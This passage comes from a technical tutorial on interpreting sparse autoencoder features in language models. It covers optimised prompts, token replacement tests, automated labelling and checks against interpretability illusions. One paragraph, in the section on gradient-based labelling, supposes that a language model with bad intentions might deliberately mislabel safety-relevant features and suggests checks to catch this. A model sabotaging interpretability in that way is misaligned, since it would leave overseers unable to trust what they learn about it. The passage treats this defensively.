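Thompson and colleagues tested three times as many prompts per second as Cardoso and colleagues, despite using a much larger model. Their card may be somewhat faster, but much of the gap probably comes from the software and the number of prompts it runs together. If a search is slow, larger batches are therefore worth trying before cutting the number of rounds. For Graham and colleagues, 150 rounds of EPO at 1.05 seconds each take about 158 seconds per run, or nearly eight minutes for all three runs on a feature.

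For a corpus scan that covers a whole model, *FADE* puts the cost at about 24 hours on one Nvidia A100, or $24. In the notation used earlier, C is 24 hours, and dividing it by the time per search gives the number of features at which scanning becomes the cheaper option:

| Time per search | Features at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|
| 80 seconds | 1,080 |
| 200 seconds | 432 |
| 5 minutes | 288 |
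| 8 minutes | 180 |

These figures are rough because the searches and the scan ran on different hardware, and a smaller corpus would take less time to scan. At 80 seconds each, searching for all 16,384 features of one Gemma Scope autoencoder would take about 15 days. If an activation ratio is needed, the total time must also include the scan, unless someone has already published the dataset maximum.

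Another option is to ask the model itself what a feature means. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) gave Gemma the question "What is the meaning of the word 'X'?" and replaced the residual-stream vector at X with the feature's decoder direction, multiplied by a scale. Gemma then completed the answer as if the feature were a word. This needs no corpus, no search and no larger model to write the explanation, and the researchers put the time at under a minute per feature.

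The explanations depend heavily on the scale. They contradict one another if it is too low and become too general to be useful if it is too high. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore generated explanations at 32 scales and chose among them using measurements of the model's internal state and confidence.

The method also describes meanings better than spellings. For a feature that fires on words beginning with "Char", the explanations mentioned gifts and beauty, apparently from "charity" and "charming". Asking the model to repeat X instead of defining it helped with this feature. An explanation has no activation value, but one can write a few sentences based on it, measure how strongly each activates the feature, and start a search from the best ones.

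## Working out from the text what a feature responds to

An activation ratio of 1.5 is a good result for a search, but it doesn't explain what the feature responds to. The text may contain one token that matters and nine left over from the start of the run. Working out which is which takes a few hundred forward passes and some careful reading:

1. Collect the best prompts from several independent runs, including fluent ones with a somewhat lower activation.
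2. Run each prompt through the full autoencoder, mark the tokens where the feature fires, and cut everything after the peak.
3. Note which tokens the model considers most likely to come next.
4. List what the prompts have in common and turn this into several guesses.
5. Replace tokens one at a time to see which of them matter.
6. Compare the prompts with the top dataset examples.
7. Write a description that covers both what activates the feature and what similar text does not.

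The runs have to be independent because prompts from the same run are often near-copies. Thompson and colleagues list seven prompts from a single EPO run on a neuron in layer 12 of Pythia 12B. All seven contain "not", "escaped" and "entirely" and end in "un". The prompts probably inherited these words from a common ancestor, so they count as little more than one observation. Five separate runs that produced the same words would be much better evidence. ADAPT keeps its groups of prompts apart partly because Cardoso and colleagues wanted independent examples for each feature.

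A feature often fires on several tokens, so marking them requires a cut-off. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 10% of the feature's highest activation. If the highest activation is 50, it marks every token with an activation above 5.

The pattern a feature responds to can extend beyond the marked token. In the 2024 experiments on Gemma, one feature fired on "and" in phrases like "left and right", and another fired on "and" after a person's name. The first seems to respond to pairs of opposites and the second to places where another name is about to follow, a difference that can't be seen from the marked tokens alone.

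The likely next tokens help identify features of the second kind, which Cardoso and colleagues call "Say X" features. The Pythia neuron in layer 12 may be similar. The obvious continuation of "escaped entirely un" is "scathed", so the neuron could be responding to the upcoming word.

A checklist helps when guessing what a feature responds to. Han and colleagues instruct their agent to consider the language, meaning and structure of the examples, and to include negative cases in each hypothesis. For instance, three prompts that end in a question about money might share a subject, a verb form or just a question mark.

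### Replacing tokens one at a time

Thompson and colleagues test which tokens matter by trying 32 substitutes at each position and measuring how much each one lowers the activation. They take the substitutes from the same kind of gradient shortlist that the search uses. For each position they record the largest and the smallest drop, which are most useful together:

| Largest drop | Smallest drop | What it suggests |
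|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | The token has little effect |
| Large | Small | The position matters, but some other tokens work about as well |
| Large | Large | The feature needs this exact token, or one that was not among the 32 |

A 12-token prompt takes 12 × 32 = 384 forward passes, the same number as twelve rounds of GCG on a single prompt. In three of the examples, a neuron in layer 2 depended on tokens near the end of the prompt, while neurons in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier words.

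Some of the listed prompts differ by only one token, so one can do a small version of the test by hand. Among the pairs for a neuron in layer 27, the simplest prompt that activates the neuron is "wont get it. I think Jace is the best m", with an activation of 2.27.

| Token replaced | Replacement | Activation before | Activation after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| final "m" | full stop | 2.27 | −0.11 | 2.38 |
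| "surprise" | "best" | 3.02 | 2.27 | 0.75 |
| "win" | "get" | 2.66 | 2.27 | 0.39 |
| "taken" | "it" | 3.30 | 3.02 | 0.28 |

The final "m" matters most, since the neuron is off without it. The other words only adjust the activation. But each row has only one substitute, so we can't tell from the first row whether the neuron responds to "m" specifically or to any token that leaves the sentence unfinished. With 32 substitutes, a minimum drop in activation close to 2.4 would point to the "m" itself, while one close to zero would mean that at least one other token works too. The "m" also looks like the start of a longer word, so the next step is to check what the model predicts after it.

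The choice of substitutes affects the result. The gradient favours the tokens on its shortlist, so they may lower the activation less than random tokens would. The shortlist also tends to leave out punctuation and formatting. It is therefore worth adding some random tokens, line breaks, brackets, and tokens sampled from the model's predictions.

Replacing one token at a time can also miss relevant tokens when any one of them is enough to activate the feature. Suppose a feature's activation is 10 whenever the text mentions a cat, and the prompt contains both "cat" and "kitten". Replacing either word leaves the other in place, so the activation stays at 10 and both words seem irrelevant. One solution is to keep each replacement that doesn't lower the activation while testing the remaining tokens. Once "cat" is gone, replacing "kitten" will turn the feature off.

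### Descriptions that a search corrected

Two of Graham and colleagues' features show opposite kinds of error. One seemed to respond to recent celebrities but responds more strongly to famous people from the past, so it needs a broader description. "Historical figures" would be too narrow, because recent celebrities also activate the feature. Living celebrities may have filled the top examples because the corpus mentions them more often, which gives them more chances to produce a high activation.

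The other feature fires mostly on the number "1" and needed a narrower description than the misleading one on Neuronpedia. The replacement test works well for cases like this. If the feature responds to "1" itself, replacing the "1" with "2" should remove most of the activation, whereas a feature for numbers in general would stay active.

In the 2024 experiments, one Gemma feature seemed to respond to statements that something is prohibited, judging by its top dataset examples and its description on Neuronpedia. The optimised prompts were more about meetings, and the researchers concluded that their first interpretation was wrong.

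This case is weaker than the other two. The search maximised the dot product with the decoder direction, so its prompts may not be the ones that activate the feature most. The two themes may also occur together, since councils and committees prohibit things at meetings. Four short sentences would help to separate them:

| | Something is prohibited | Nothing is prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| A meeting | "The committee met and banned smoking." | "The committee met and had lunch." |
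| No meeting | "The sign says smoking is banned." | "The sign says lunch is ready." |

If the feature responds to meetings, both sentences in the top row should activate it. If only the first sentence does, the feature may need both themes to activate. Testing several versions of each sentence would make the result depend less on individual words.

A search can also reach a high activation through a shortcut unrelated to the expected meaning. In the story task, Graham and colleagues wanted to make "rash" a more likely description of a politician's healthcare plan, but EPO produced text about shingles, which made the medical sense of "rash" more likely. They point out that shortcuts can be informative when the target is a feature. If a feature that supposedly responds to a concept activates just as strongly on an unrelated use of the same word, it probably responds to the word.

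### Descriptions that a search confirmed or extended

The GPT-2 feature for legalisation is a simple confirmation. The 2024 researchers picked it arbitrarily, because its number, 234, has three consecutive digits. Their first EPO run found a mostly readable prompt that fitted the existing description and activated the feature more than any dataset example. Their dataset had only about 3 million tokens, so beating its maximum was not especially hard. The prompt's match with the description is better evidence, because the search had no access to that description.

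The Pythia neuron that responds to "for example" is the best-documented case, with results from 60 runs. Thompson and colleagues list 14 of the prompts, and these are the endings of seven:

| End of the prompt | Activation |
|---|---|
| "specific frequency, so for example" | 7.34 |
| "omissions, example f.ie." | 7.43 |
| "reported alterations (* ejemplo" | 7.64 |
| "Source (For exampl," | 8.06 |
| "a topic, for EX'd example" | 8.85 |
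| "used number (so for example" | 10.13 |
| "%). example," | 10.16 |

The text contains the Spanish word "ejemplo" and the misspellings "exampl" and "exmaple", so it supports a description such as "phrases that introduce an example, in English or Spanish, including misspelled ones" better than "the phrase 'for example'". The reader would have to test whether the neuron responds to other languages.

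Thompson and colleagues suggest that the neuron responds to several phrases and adds up the evidence, which would explain why combinations such as "ie for example" activate it so strongly. In a post about the paper, they say that "example f.ie." activates it more than "f.ex." or "i.e" does. This is plausible, but the 14 prompts are weak evidence for it because their other words differ. The two highest activations come from ordinary phrases, "example" and "so for example". The second phrase also appears in the first row, with an activation 2.79 lower, so the surrounding words must matter a good deal. A fair comparison would put "ie", "for example" and "ie for example" in turn into the same prompt.

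The prompts have other things in common that are worth testing. In seven of the 14, an opening bracket comes just before the phrase. The two with the highest activations both mention a percentage, one as a word and one as a sign. These patterns may be accidents of the search, or the neuron may respond more to examples in technical instructions. Replacing the bracket with a comma and "percent" with an unrelated noun would help to tell which.

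The search also found fairly readable prompts that activated the neuron more than the dataset examples did. At a cross-entropy of 4, close to the average for short passages of the Pile, the difference was 1 to 1.5 units.

### Texts that explain little

Some features depend only on the last few tokens, such as the Gemma feature for warnings about explicit material. A researcher can then read only those tokens, or repeat the search with prompts of four or five tokens, which contain less irrelevant text.

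The prompts that repeated "quite" have the opposite problem, because the trigger is obvious but its context is missing. They don't show whether the feature responds to every "quite" or mainly to a particular use, such as "quite a few" or "not quite". The 2024 researchers displayed prompts with lower activations because these were more readable. Another option is to keep only the last "quite", put it into various ordinary phrases, and compare the activations.

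What one neuron in layer 3 of Pythia 12B responds to remained unclear even after a successful search. EPO found text that activated the neuron more strongly than its dataset maximum of 4.6, and the replacement test showed that the activation depends heavily on the last few tokens. But those tokens had no common theme. Some were words for components, such as "nodal", "modules" and "subsystem". Others were list markers such as "1:" and "2:", and the word "depending" also had a strong effect.

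Thompson and colleagues conclude that the prompts give only a little evidence about what this neuron does. Unlike the neuron for examples, it responds to several unrelated things even at its highest activations. When a sparse autoencoder feature behaves this way, an accurate description lists the separate triggers. A single theme, such as "technical structure", would also cover a lot of text that doesn't activate the neuron.

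Other patterns are hard to guess because they aren't in the words themselves. Cardoso and colleagues mention features that respond to the structure of a text, and features that raise the probability of a word that may not follow in the dataset examples.

### Tokens that the feature promotes

The token "shenan", the beginning of "shenanigans", doesn't fit the pattern of its feature, which fires on repeated tokens. The 2024 researchers suspected that the feature promotes "shenan" in the model's output.

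A short calculation shows why a search might then choose it. Let v be the decoder direction and U_w the vector that the model uses to score token w as the next token. Leaving aside the later layers and the final normalisation, adding v to the residual stream changes that score by

U_w · v

Gemma uses the same vectors to embed tokens and to predict them, so U_w equals the embedding E_w. When token w is in the prompt, the residual stream at its position starts from a multiple of E_w. The search was maximising the dot product of the residual stream with v, which therefore includes a multiple of E_w · v. A token that the feature strongly promotes can raise this dot product just by being in the prompt, even if the encoder does not respond to it.

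To test this explanation for any stray token, one can run the encoder to see whether the feature's activation is zero there, and rank the whole vocabulary by E_w · v to see whether the token is near the top. If both are true, the token belongs in a description of the feature's effect on the output, not in the description of what activates it.

Liu and colleagues' agent maintains separate hypotheses from the start about what activates the feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are related. To test what the feature promotes, the agent intervenes on the feature in texts that activate it and examines how the model's output changes. For a feature that fires on "and" between two names, the first hypothesis would be about the earlier name and the second about the next name.

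### Letting a language model write the description

Once someone has marked the tokens that activate the feature, a language model can read the text and explain what the feature responds to. This costs little compared with the search. EleutherAI estimates about half a cent per feature with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that explanations from language models were similar to human ones.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors* describes a recent method for corpus text. The method sorts documents into groups by the feature's highest activation in each, with a separate group for documents where the feature is off. It then takes ten documents from across the groups, cuts each to a short passage around the peak token, and marks tokens with angle brackets. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reads the passages, arranged by group, and writes a description of at most 20 words.

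Optimised prompts could go into the same request as an extra group above the others. The request should include a note that a search produced this group. Otherwise the language model may describe the feature as responding to garbled text, since that is the most obvious thing the optimised prompts have in common. Results from the replacement test would also help, especially pairs of nearly identical prompts where one activates the feature and the other does not. Graham and colleagues suggest that their methods could lead to more precise automatic descriptions, but they did not measure this.

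*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) produces descriptions without any example texts. Like the self-explanation method described earlier, it adds the feature's decoder direction to a model's residual stream and asks the model to explain it. But it first trains the layers after that point on descriptions from Neuronpedia, filtered for quality.

With Gemma 3 27B and 48,000 training descriptions, the new descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52.3% of 1,000 layer 16 features that the model had not seen in training. With 12,000 training descriptions, agreement fell from 48.1% at layer 16 to 24.5% at layer 53. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, reached 19.6% at layer 7 and 3.9% at layer 22.

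Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a description can agree with Neuronpedia's and still be wrong, because Neuronpedia's descriptions are themselves guesses based on top dataset examples. A model trained on them may learn their typical mistakes, so its descriptions are most useful as additional guesses to test against the optimised prompts.

### Optimising the label itself

Gradient descent can also search for a feature's description. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (Schulz and Fallows, 2025) introduced the method for finding one-word labels mentioned earlier in connection with continuous tokens. The idea is that judging whether a word fits a label is easier for a language model than coming up with the label.

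They show Llama 3 8B a sentence, one word from it and a candidate label, and ask whether the word is an example of that concept. The model answers 0 or 1, and the relative scores of the two answers give a probability. The label is a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce

L = L_acc + λ_ent L_ent + λ_KL L_KL

The three terms are

L_acc = −(1/n) Σ_t [f_t ln m_t + (1 − f_t) ln(1 − m_t)]

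L_ent = −Σ_w p_w ln p_w

L_KL = Σ_w p_w ln(p_w / q_w)

In the first term, f_t is 1 if the feature is active on word t and 0 otherwise, and m_t is the model's probability that the word fits the label. This term is small when the label predicts the activations well. In the other two terms, p_w is the weight of token w in the label. The second term favours a single token over a mixture. A label split evenly between two tokens has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69, which adds 0.14 to the loss at the entropy weight of 0.2 that Schulz and Fallows used for their animal feature. The third term penalises tokens that would be odd as a label, using q_w, the probability that the model gives token w in the label's place in the question.

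They tested the method on artificial features, which they created by marking words in short texts as active or inactive:

| Active on | Test text | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Sentences | "animal" |
| Mammals | Word list with many other animals | "mamm" |
| Chinese text | Chinese and English sentences | "中文" ("Chinese") |
| Numbers | Digits, number words and other words | "number" |
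| Mammals | Sentences with few other animals | "animal" |
| Palindromes | Sentences | "a" |

The first four labels are right, though "mamm" takes some guessing. The vocabulary contains the token "mammals", but it never gained much weight. For Chinese text, "Chinese" briefly led around step 40. The search then seemed to stall until it suddenly settled on the Chinese word at about step 280.

The failure with mammals came from the choice of examples. Schulz and Fallows balanced their training batches so that half the words were active, but few of the inactive words were animals. In a batch of 50 mammals and 50 other words, one of which is "frog", the label "animal" is wrong only about "frog". It is therefore 99% accurate, and the search gains little by choosing "mammal" instead. If 25 of the inactive words are animals such as frogs and ducks, the accuracy of "animal" falls to 75%. With more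 of these animals in the data, the method did find "mamm".

Anyone who describes a feature from examples can make the same mistake, whether or not they use gradient descent. The replacement test is a good way to find the missing cases, because swapping "dog" for "frog" in an otherwise identical prompt produces the kind of inactive example that separates the two labels.

The palindrome feature failed for a different reason. Llama could not reliably recognise palindromes even when given the correct label, so that label would not have scored well. A stronger model might fix this, but any method that relies on a language model to recognise the pattern has the same weakness.

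Several other limits make the method hard to use on real features for now. A label can be only one token long, which rules out descriptions like "phrases that introduce an example". Real activations vary in strength, so one would have to choose a threshold or change the question. The question also treats each word separately, which doesn't suit features for repetition or for links between distant words. Schulz and Fallows adjusted the settings for each feature, and optimising separately for each one takes more computation than asking a language model for a description.

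They see a possible use in safety research, where a language model with bad intentions might deliberately give poor labels to features that matter for safety. In their method, the language model never proposes a label, but it still judges which words fit, so it could distort the result by answering wrongly. Checking its judgements on words where the right answer is obvious would make this harder to hide.

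## Checking whether the reading holds for ordinary text

A description of a feature can fit the optimised text well and still be wrong about most of the text that activates the feature. The search looks for the highest activation any text can reach, and ordinary documents may never come near it. This is the main objection to interpreting features from constructed text, and it also applies, to a lesser degree, to the top examples from a corpus.

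### Patterns that hold only at the top

The best-known warning, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), predates sparse autoencoders. It examined the sentences that most activated individual BERT neurons in several corpora. A neuron's top sentences in one corpus could suggest a single simple pattern, while its top sentences in another suggested an unrelated one. Someone who looked at only one corpus would have had no reason to doubt the pattern they found.

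Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and to the fact that a corpus covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. For example, suppose a neuron adds up two quantities, one high for text about sport and the other high for questions. Its top sentences would all be about sport in a corpus of match reports and would all be questions in a corpus of exam papers. A search for the text that activates it most would probably find questions about sport, which score high on both quantities, and a reader might conclude that the neuron activates only when both are present.

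A pattern can also hold at high activations but fail at lower ones. The Pythia neuron that responds to "for example" also responds to unrelated prompts, with activations of up to 5. A successful search returns text with high activations, so it won't show these weaker responses.

Sparse autoencoder features should do better than neurons here. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested how recognisable features are at different activation strengths. They showed a person or a language model five short passages and asked them to pick out the intruder, which did not activate the feature at all. The other four activated it to a similar degree. Random guessing finds the intruder 20% of the time.

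The researchers served as the human testers and judged 105 features from a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 64% of the time overall and 78% when the other passages came from the top of the activation range. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but still well above chance, and it stayed above 75% for the most recognisable features. The test may somewhat overstate how recognisable the features are, because highlighting marked the active tokens in the four real passages but random tokens in the intruder, which could have helped the testers identify it.

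In a second test, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different part of the activation range. When four passages were among the strongest and one was among the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51% of the time. If each feature detected one pattern, strong and weak passages would look alike and the model would succeed close to 20% of the time, as expected by chance. The strongest passages therefore often share something that the weakest lack, and a description based only on the strongest may be too narrow.

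### What the corpus leaves out

The usual reply to the objection is that a corpus also gives a partial view of a feature. If narrow corpora cause the illusion, a search that isn't limited to a corpus may reveal patterns that those corpora lack, such as the misspelling "exmaple" in Pythia.

The seemingly dead features in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* are the clearest case, since no text in the corpus activated them. Of those that the researchers did activate, 73% fired on a two-token prompt, made up of the start token and one other, so the missing trigger was often a single token. But few documents begin with an arbitrary token, and models can treat positions near the start unusually, so it is worth checking whether the same token also activates the feature in the middle of a sentence.

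Liu and colleagues compared the two sources of evidence on 100 Gemma Scope features. Their agent, DAFI, started either from Neuronpedia's corpus examples or from a scan of the whole vocabulary, with each token placed directly after the start token. They scored the final descriptions on how well they predicted whether new texts would activate the feature. Starting from the corpus examples gave a score of 91.4%, and starting from the vocabulary scan gave 88.5%. For some features, the scan found activating tokens that the available corpus examples did not contain.

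Constructed text can therefore support a description nearly as well as a corpus can, at least when an agent then tests the description. The tests matter a lot, because the vocabulary scan alone scored only 72.7%.

### Random directions as a warning

A high activation is informative only if the same search would fail on a meaningless direction. Thompson and colleagues tested this in Pythia 12B, whose residual stream has 5,120 dimensions. They drew 50 random directions at each of seven layers, 350 in total, and searched for text that aligned the residual stream with each one. They scored the results using the z-score described earlier, the number of standard deviations above the mean of 1,024 random prompts.

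EPO reached alignment values many standard deviations above the mean at every layer, though they were substantially lower in the middle layers. If alignment followed a normal distribution, the best of 1,024 random prompts would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and reaching 7.5 standard deviations would take about 30 trillion random prompts. Thompson and colleagues estimated about one trillion, but either number is far too many to sample.

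Nobody had any reason to think these directions meant anything. So when a search drives a feature far above its value on random text, the high activation shows that the search works, but not that the feature is meaningful.

A pattern in the text becomes evidence only when it predicts the activation on text that the reader has not yet seen, because people are good at finding something that ten sentences have in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that the same illusion arises for directions, which are linear combinations of activations, as well as for single neurons.

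A corpus scan did slightly better than EPO when cross-entropy had to stay below 6. Prompts about three standard deviations below the best alignment had about the same cross-entropy as text from the Pile. This suggests that, for random directions, EPO beat the corpus mainly by finding prompts unlike ordinary text.

This does not hold for every target. EPO found fairly readable prompts that activated the "for example" neuron more strongly than corpus examples did. That neuron responds to phrases that people can combine in a readable sentence, whereas a random direction may respond most strongly to a mixture of things that seldom occur together. Comparing activations on fluent optimised text and corpus text is therefore more useful for understanding a feature than finding the highest activation regardless of fluency.

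### Interference

Random directions can reach high values because they overlap with directions that the model does use. The same overlaps affect features. Suppose the residual-stream vector is a sum of decoder directions v_j, each with a strength a_j. If e_i is the encoder direction of feature i and b_i its bias, the pre-activation is

z_i = a_i (e_i · v_i) + Σ_{j≠i} a_j (e_i · v_j) + b_i

The first term comes from the feature's own pattern. The sum is interference from other patterns whose directions overlap with the encoder direction. Their contributions can be positive or negative, and in ordinary text they partly cancel.

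A search can select text in which the interference from other active features doesn't cancel. For a rough estimate, suppose an autoencoder has 16,384 features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, with random directions of length one. Two directions then typically overlap by about 1/√2304, or 0.02. If 60 other features are active with a strength of 20 each, their combined interference in ordinary text is typically about 20 × 0.02 × √60, or 3. If the 60 features were instead the ones with the largest positive overlaps, averaging about 0.06 each, the interference would be about 75.

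No text is likely to activate exactly those 60 features, and training reduces the most harmful overlaps. But a small part of the 75 is enough for a search to exceed a dataset maximum of 30. The search can also combine patterns that never occur together in documents, and training probably did little to correct for their combined effect.

To look for interference, you can run the full encoder at the peak token and list the other active features with their contributions, a_j (e_i · v_j), then do the same for the feature's top dataset examples. If other features contribute much more in the optimised text than in the dataset examples, the extra activation is weak evidence about the feature's own pattern. This check is approximate because an autoencoder does not reconstruct the residual stream perfectly.

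### Whether the feature fires on similar text

A feature may stay off on some text that fits its description, even if the description is correct. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define sensitivity as the probability that a feature fires on new text similar to its activating examples. A search cannot measure sensitivity because it discards the texts that fail to activate the feature.

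For each feature, GPT-4.1 mini received 15 activating passages, ten with the highest activations and five sampled across the activation range. Each passage contained the activating token and ten tokens on either side. The model wrote ten similar texts without being given a description of the feature. The feature's sensitivity score is the share of those texts that activated it at all.

The main test used an autoencoder with about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 fired often enough and kept firing when the passages were cut short. Most of these had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 that also scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, including 23 at 0.2 or lower.

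Chance probably doesn't explain most of these cases, even with only ten texts per feature. If all 1,347 features truly fired on 90% of similar texts, only about two would score 0.5 or lower. The generated texts also seem to have been good imitations. In a blind comparison, human raters judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

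Absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. If an autoencoder has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, training for sparsity favours using only the algebra feature on text about algebra. The mathematics feature then tends not to activate on algebra. A search for text that activates it would turn up no algebra, and a reader would have no reason to suspect an exception.

Larger autoencoders had lower sensitivity, averaging 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. These averages are probably too high, since Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that need a long context. A feature can still be useful without firing on every similar text, but a good description mentions the exceptions.

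### How much a one-token edit can change

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) asked how easily a small edit can switch features on or off. They adapted GCG so that it could change only one token of a sentence or add one at the end. They attacked each position separately and averaged the results so that a single vulnerable position could not dominate. After each sentence they added "The previous sentence is about" and read the features at the last token.

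The experiments covered Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3 8B. In the main results, for layer 30 of Gemma 2 9B, the attacks could switch on more than 60% of selected features that were off in the original text but active on an unrelated sentence. Attempts to switch features off succeeded about 90% of the time. When the goal was to change as many of the active features as possible, only 20% to 30% of the original set remained.

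Ordinary edits were much less disruptive. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 50 versions of each sentence, each with one word replaced by a synonym. None of the selected features switched on or off, although the overlap between the full sets of active features fell by about 30%. The selected features had the highest or lowest activation on the original sentence, so the test did not include features close to their threshold, which are the easiest to change.

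The model's representation of a sentence seemed to keep most of its meaning after an adversarial edit. Linear probes that detected the topic or sentiment of the original sentences missed it in at most 4.5% more cases after the edit. The probes tested for broad properties, such as whether a headline was about business, so they could fail to detect smaller changes. But the result suggests that a feature can switch on without much change in what the model represents.

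Replacing a token to test a reading is the same kind of edit that a search for the maximum makes many times. So if the replacement turns the feature off, the token may belong to the pattern, or the replacement may just have caused interference. Several ordinary replacements are better evidence than one selected by a search.

### Inserting the tokens into other text

If a search keeps returning the same few tokens, the simplest test is to insert them into text unrelated to the supposed pattern. Ma, Liang and colleagues did this for features that seemed to respond to reasoning (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, 2026).

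They first compared activations on reasoning text (worked solutions and explanations) with activations on general web text, and kept the 100 features with the largest difference. This is a common way to find features for a behaviour, but reasoning text also contains more words like "wait" and "let", so some of these features may respond only to the words. For each feature, they found the tokens and short phrases with the highest average activation in the reasoning text. They then inserted a few of these into the web text, either at the beginning, spread throughout, in place of other words, or together with the words that usually precede them.

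Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the insertions noticeably raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the candidate features. A feature counted as affected if the most effective kind of insertion raised its average activation by at least 0.2 standard deviations, which is a low bar. For Gemma 3 and a version of Llama trained on reasoning, 23% to 66% of the candidates passed a stricter cut-off of 0.8 standard deviations.

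Features that did not respond to inserted tokens went through a second test. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature responds to and wrote texts that matched the guess but contained no reasoning. Such a text counted against the feature if it reached half of the feature's highest activation on the reasoning text. Gemini also paraphrased the reasoning passages that most activated the feature, and a paraphrase counted against the feature if it stayed below 5% of that highest activation. Gemini had up to ten attempts to find examples of both kinds.

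None of the 248 features tested in this way qualified as a reasoning feature. Some activated on openings such as "Let's break down", and others on formal phrases such as "The problem asks". The standard was strict, since a feature had to stay inactive on every imitation of reasoning and active on every rewording of genuine reasoning. The same model, Gemini, wrote the counterexamples and made the final classification. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out many features representing reasoning together.

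They offer a mathematical reason why an autoencoder might favour such cues. Suppose text with reasoning always adds a fixed cue direction of strength a to the residual stream, plus a part of total size b that varies from text to text and is spread over m other directions. If the autoencoder has one feature for each direction and a penalty of λ per unit of activation, the best code sets every coordinate smaller than λ/2 to zero and shrinks the rest by λ/2.

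With a = b = 1, m = 100 and λ = 0.5, the cue falls from 1 to 0.75 and keeps 56% of its squared size. The varying part keeps less than 1.5% of its squared size, because its coordinates are typically only 0.1 and nearly all of them fall below the cut-off of 0.25. The example leaves out most of how real autoencoders learn, but it shows how sparsity can preserve a recurring word while losing the more varied content around it.

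A search for the maximum is likely to find cue words quickly, because inserting one raises the activation at once. If it returns "wait" and "let" for a supposed reasoning feature, the next step is to insert those words into recipes, news reports and other unrelated text. If the feature responds strongly, its description should name the words. If it stays off, the words probably need a certain context, which a search with a longer prompt might reveal. In either case, the feature may still help detect reasoning, since the words and the reasoning often occur together.

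### What activates a feature and what it does

Everything so far concerns which text activates a feature. The feature's effect on what the model writes is a separate question, because it depends on the feature's decoder direction and on how later layers process what the feature adds.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* compares feature descriptions based on activating text with those based on output. One output-based method ranks the vocabulary by how directly the feature's decoder direction promotes each token. The other sets the feature to a high activation on 32 random prompts and records which next tokens become more or less likely.

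To test how well a description captured a feature's effect on output, the researchers amplified the feature while the model wrote text, and did the same for two random features. GPT-4o mini then chose which of the three sets of texts matched the description. For residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, it chose correctly for 49% of descriptions based on activating text and 55% to 57% of those based on output. Guessing would be correct 33% of the time. Descriptions based on activating text were better at predicting what activates the feature, and descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence did best overall.

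The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 Gemma Scope features. They were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the output description was a more general version of the other, and in another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13% had no clear connection. One feature in the paper fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war, which together suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

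Liu and colleagues built this distinction into DAFI, which describes the input, the output and the relation between them. It tests each description separately and revises only those that fail, for up to ten rounds.

For the input description, a language model writes texts that should activate the feature and closely related texts that should not. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates. If the feature fires on 90% of the first group but stays off on only 50% of the second, the score is 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.4, or 0.64, so an overly broad description cannot score well.

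To test the output description, DAFI amplifies the feature at the token where it is most active and records the change in every next-token score. It adds up the increases the description covers, subtracts the decreases it wrongly covers, and divides by the total increase. Suppose a feature raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "of" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 3. The description "affectionate words" gets 5/6, or 0.83. "Adjectives" also covers "fierce", so it gets (5 − 3)/6, or 0.33, below the pass mark of 0.5.

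Of 250 Gemma Scope features, 215 ended up with input and output descriptions that both passed. The two had different meanings for 70.7% of these features:

| Relation | Share | Activated by | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Different but related | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| No established link | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

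The share of features with the same meaning is lower than the 41% in the manual comparison, but the two studies used different criteria for "the same meaning". A more lenient reader might count tourism and Malibu as one theme, for example, because they are closely related. The classification also relied partly on language models. The exact percentage therefore matters less than the large differences both studies found for many features.

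A search that maximises the encoder's output would find text about tourism for the second feature in the table. "Tourism" would correctly describe what activates the feature, but someone who amplified it to make a model write about tourism in general would get names of destinations. For "progress", the optimised text would give no hint of what amplifying the feature does.

### A checklist

Before relying on a description that came from optimised text, run these five checks:

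1. Read passages with middling activations. Divide the feature's range in a corpus into bands and take several passages from each, without looking only at the highest. If the pattern disappears below a certain activation, include that level in the description. Prompts from the middle of a search run are no substitute, because most of them are early versions of the final prompt.
2. Write near-miss texts that should not activate the feature. Some should keep the key tokens but change the subject, and others should keep the subject but leave out the pattern. Insert the key tokens into a few unrelated documents as well. If the feature fires on these texts, the description is probably wrong or too narrow.
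3. Paraphrase passages that do activate the feature. Preserve the supposed pattern and change the wording, especially the tokens that the replacement test marked as important. If most paraphrases fail, the feature responds to particular words or has exceptions that the description should mention.
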